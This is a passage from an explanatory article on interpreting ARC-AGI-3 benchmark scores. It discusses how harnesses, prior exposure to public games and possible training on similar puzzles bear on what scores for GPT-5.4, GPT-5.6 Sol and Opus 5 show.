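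More specific help may not carry over to other games at all. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another, it scored 0% both ways. For this reason, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper excludes public-set scores from its official leaderboard. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human play.

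Knowledge of the games from training is harder to rule out than knowledge from the prompt. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, and Rodionov warns that the models may recognise the games from the screen even with every name removed.

GPT-5.4 is a cleaner case because it came out before the launch. It scored 0.2% on the hidden games in the official test, and 34% on the public ones as Rodionov's textual agent at the same effort setting. Three of the public games had been available since a preview in July 2025, but perfect recall of all three would explain only 12 of the 34 points. The public games also don't seem easy enough to explain the gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the hidden ones under official conditions. Most likely, GPT-5.4 already had enough knowledge to play many of these games, but the official test gave it little chance to use it. The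 scores below 1% at launch were therefore poor evidence that models lacked core knowledge.

The scores near 100% on hidden games are better evidence that current models can learn such games as efficiently as people, but they don't show that the ability comes from text and code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles with rewards for exploring and working out rules. There is no evidence that it trained on the actual games. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 did not beat Fable 5 or Kimi K3 by more than the margin of error, which is consistent with its gain being partly specific to ARC-AGI-3. If a model learned to explore by playing thousands of grid games, it would have acquired its expectations much as a practised player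 does, and its scores would be weak evidence of what it had learned from reading.
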